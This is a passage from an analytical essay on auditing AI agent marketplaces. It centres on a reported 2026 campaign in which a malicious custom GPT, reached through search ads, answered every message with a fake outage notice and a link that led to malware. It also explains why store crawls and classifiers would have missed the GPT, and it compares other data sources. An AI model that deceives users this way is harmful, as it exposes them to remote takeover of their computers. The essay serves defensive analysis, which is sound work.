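In late September 2026, the security company Huntress reported that attackers were using a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6" to spread malware. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Huntress had responded to at least 40 incidents involving one Google Sites domain, and confirmed that two of them had come through a custom GPT. Huntress therefore probably found the GPT by tracing attacks on its customers' computers rather than by searching the GPT Store.

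Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, describes the 40 incidents as infections related to the campaign, but Huntress had confirmed only two infections through the GPT. The other victims may have reached the Google Sites page some other way, or there may not have been enough evidence to tell.

People who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw a sponsored result that led to Plus 5.6, which was on the real ChatGPT website. Whatever they typed, it replied that the service was having problems and gave them a link to a "backup domain". That site showed a fake security check with instructions to run a command, which gave the attackers remote control of the victims' computers.

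*A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed one GPT on 25 September and that researchers found another from the same campaign two days later. When Zorz wrote on 29 September, the second GPT was still online but no longer led to the fake check.

A crawl of the GPT Store probably wouldn't have caught either of them. They may not have been listed there, and the attackers didn't need to list them, because the ads took victims straight to the GPT's page. If Plus 5.6 was listed, it may not have been online for long. Huntress says such campaigns often last only hours or days. A crawl every two weeks has about a 4% chance of finding a GPT that is online for 12 hours, and about a 36% chance of finding one that is online for five days.

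The auditor would then have had to recognize it. GPTracker's classifier, which looked for forbidden subjects, could easily have passed a GPT that just seemed to be a new version of ChatGPT. A single message would have exposed Plus 5.6, but OpenAI's message limits make it impractical to message every GPT. An auditor who first tested the second GPT on 29 September would have found no malicious link.

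Checking only the newest GPTs might not have worked either. Personal accounts could no longer create GPTs. But according to the OpenAI help page quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*, people could still edit old ones, and Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces could still create new ones. The attackers may therefore have used a workspace account or rewritten an old GPT, whose creation date would have made it look well established.

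A better audit would have started where the victims did, on Google. An auditor could search for "chatgpt" several times a day from different countries, follow any sponsored link to a custom GPT, and send the GPT one message. This takes a few dozen searches a day, though it would miss ads that Google shows only to certain people. OpenAI could do more, for instance by looking for GPTs that answer every message with the same text and an outside link.

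Retiring custom GPTs will close this route, but attackers have already used similar ones that don't involve a store. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) describes malicious ads that led to a Claude artifact, a page that someone had made with Claude and published. The malware reached 29 organizations. Trend Micro followed another campaign from April to June 2026 that used shared Claude chats, and 82.8% of its traffic came from attempts to reach people searching for AI development tools.

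### What other sources add

Other kinds of data can fill some of these gaps, but each has its own bias.

| Source | What it can show that an audit can't | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers' usage data | Real use, including by private agents | Covers one company's customers, and the company chooses what to publish |
| OpenRouter's token data | Real use of models from many providers | Covers developers who buy through OpenRouter, and gives long tasks more weight |
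| Surveys of deployers | Agents inside companies, and what they are for | Depends on who answers and what they know |
| Incident reports | Actual harm | Covers only incidents that someone noticed and reported |
| Catalogues of deployed agents | Products that aren't in a store | Favours well-known and well-documented products |

The share of agent activity that involves software shows how much the source matters. It is 67% of published MCP tools and 90% of server downloads in Stein's data, but 58% of the tokens in a study of OpenRouter that Stein cites. (OpenRouter is a service through which developers buy access to models from many companies, and tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.)

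The download figure is probably too high, as the comparison with Smithery suggested. The token figure has a different problem. Stein cites it as evidence that most developers use agents for programming, but a share of tokens isn't a share of developers or of tasks. A coding agent may read thousands of lines of code to fix one bug. If the average programming task uses three times as many tokens as other tasks, then 58% of tokens corresponds to only about 32% of tasks:

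(58 / 3) / (58 / 3 + 42) ≈ 0.32

The ratio of three is invented, and the real one could be larger or smaller.

Stein also cites usage data from Anthropic and a catalogue of 67 agents, both of which likewise show a concentration in software. Most of the sources that show this over-represent developers, so they could all overstate software's share. In another study Stein cites, productivity and learning were the main uses. That study covered Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which attracts different users. It is therefore safer to conclude that software is the largest use among developers than that it is the largest use of agents overall.

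Surveys can cover the company agents that crawlers miss. Stein cites a survey of 306 people who had put agents into use, which found that most of their agents handled tasks with only a few steps. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at most about ±6 percentage points, but people who agree to answer a survey aren't a random sample. A manager also may not know which skills the staff have installed. In surveys of ordinary users, many respondents don't distinguish between using an agent and using a chatbot.

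Incident reports come closest to measuring harm, but they need as much checking as a scanner's warnings. The security company Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases tagged as involving AI and confirmed only 34 as malicious activity involving AI. Another 25 involved harmless AI developer tools that set off an alarm, and 27 merely contained an AI-related keyword. The tag's precision was about 40%. Analysts found four more cases in other investigations, so the tag caught at most 34 of the 38 known cases, or 89%.

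According to Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*, 35 of those 38 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 involved attacks on AI products, brands or the ecosystem around them. They included a fake Claude website, which no marketplace audit would have found. But the 38 cases don't show the rate of harm per agent, because nobody knows how many agents Sophos's customers were running.

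### Why audits are still worth doing

One advantage of marketplace audits over providers' usage data is that the company being studied doesn't choose which results to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI can see far more of what their customers do, but outsiders have to accept the companies' categories and totals. An auditor can choose her own definition of a bad listing and apply it to several competing stores.

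If an auditor saves the marketplace listings, others can recheck her work. Yang and colleagues did this and rejected many earlier "malicious" labels. Researchers can't recheck work based on private conversations that only the provider may read.

Audits can also give an earlier warning than incident reports, which come only after someone has been harmed. Stein gives the example of a sharp rise in downloads of tools that guess passwords by trying many combinations, which could be an early sign that criminals were gaining new abilities, before anyone had reported a break-in. A regulator worried that many banking agents might withdraw money at the same time has no past cases to study, but can already count the tools that would let them do it.
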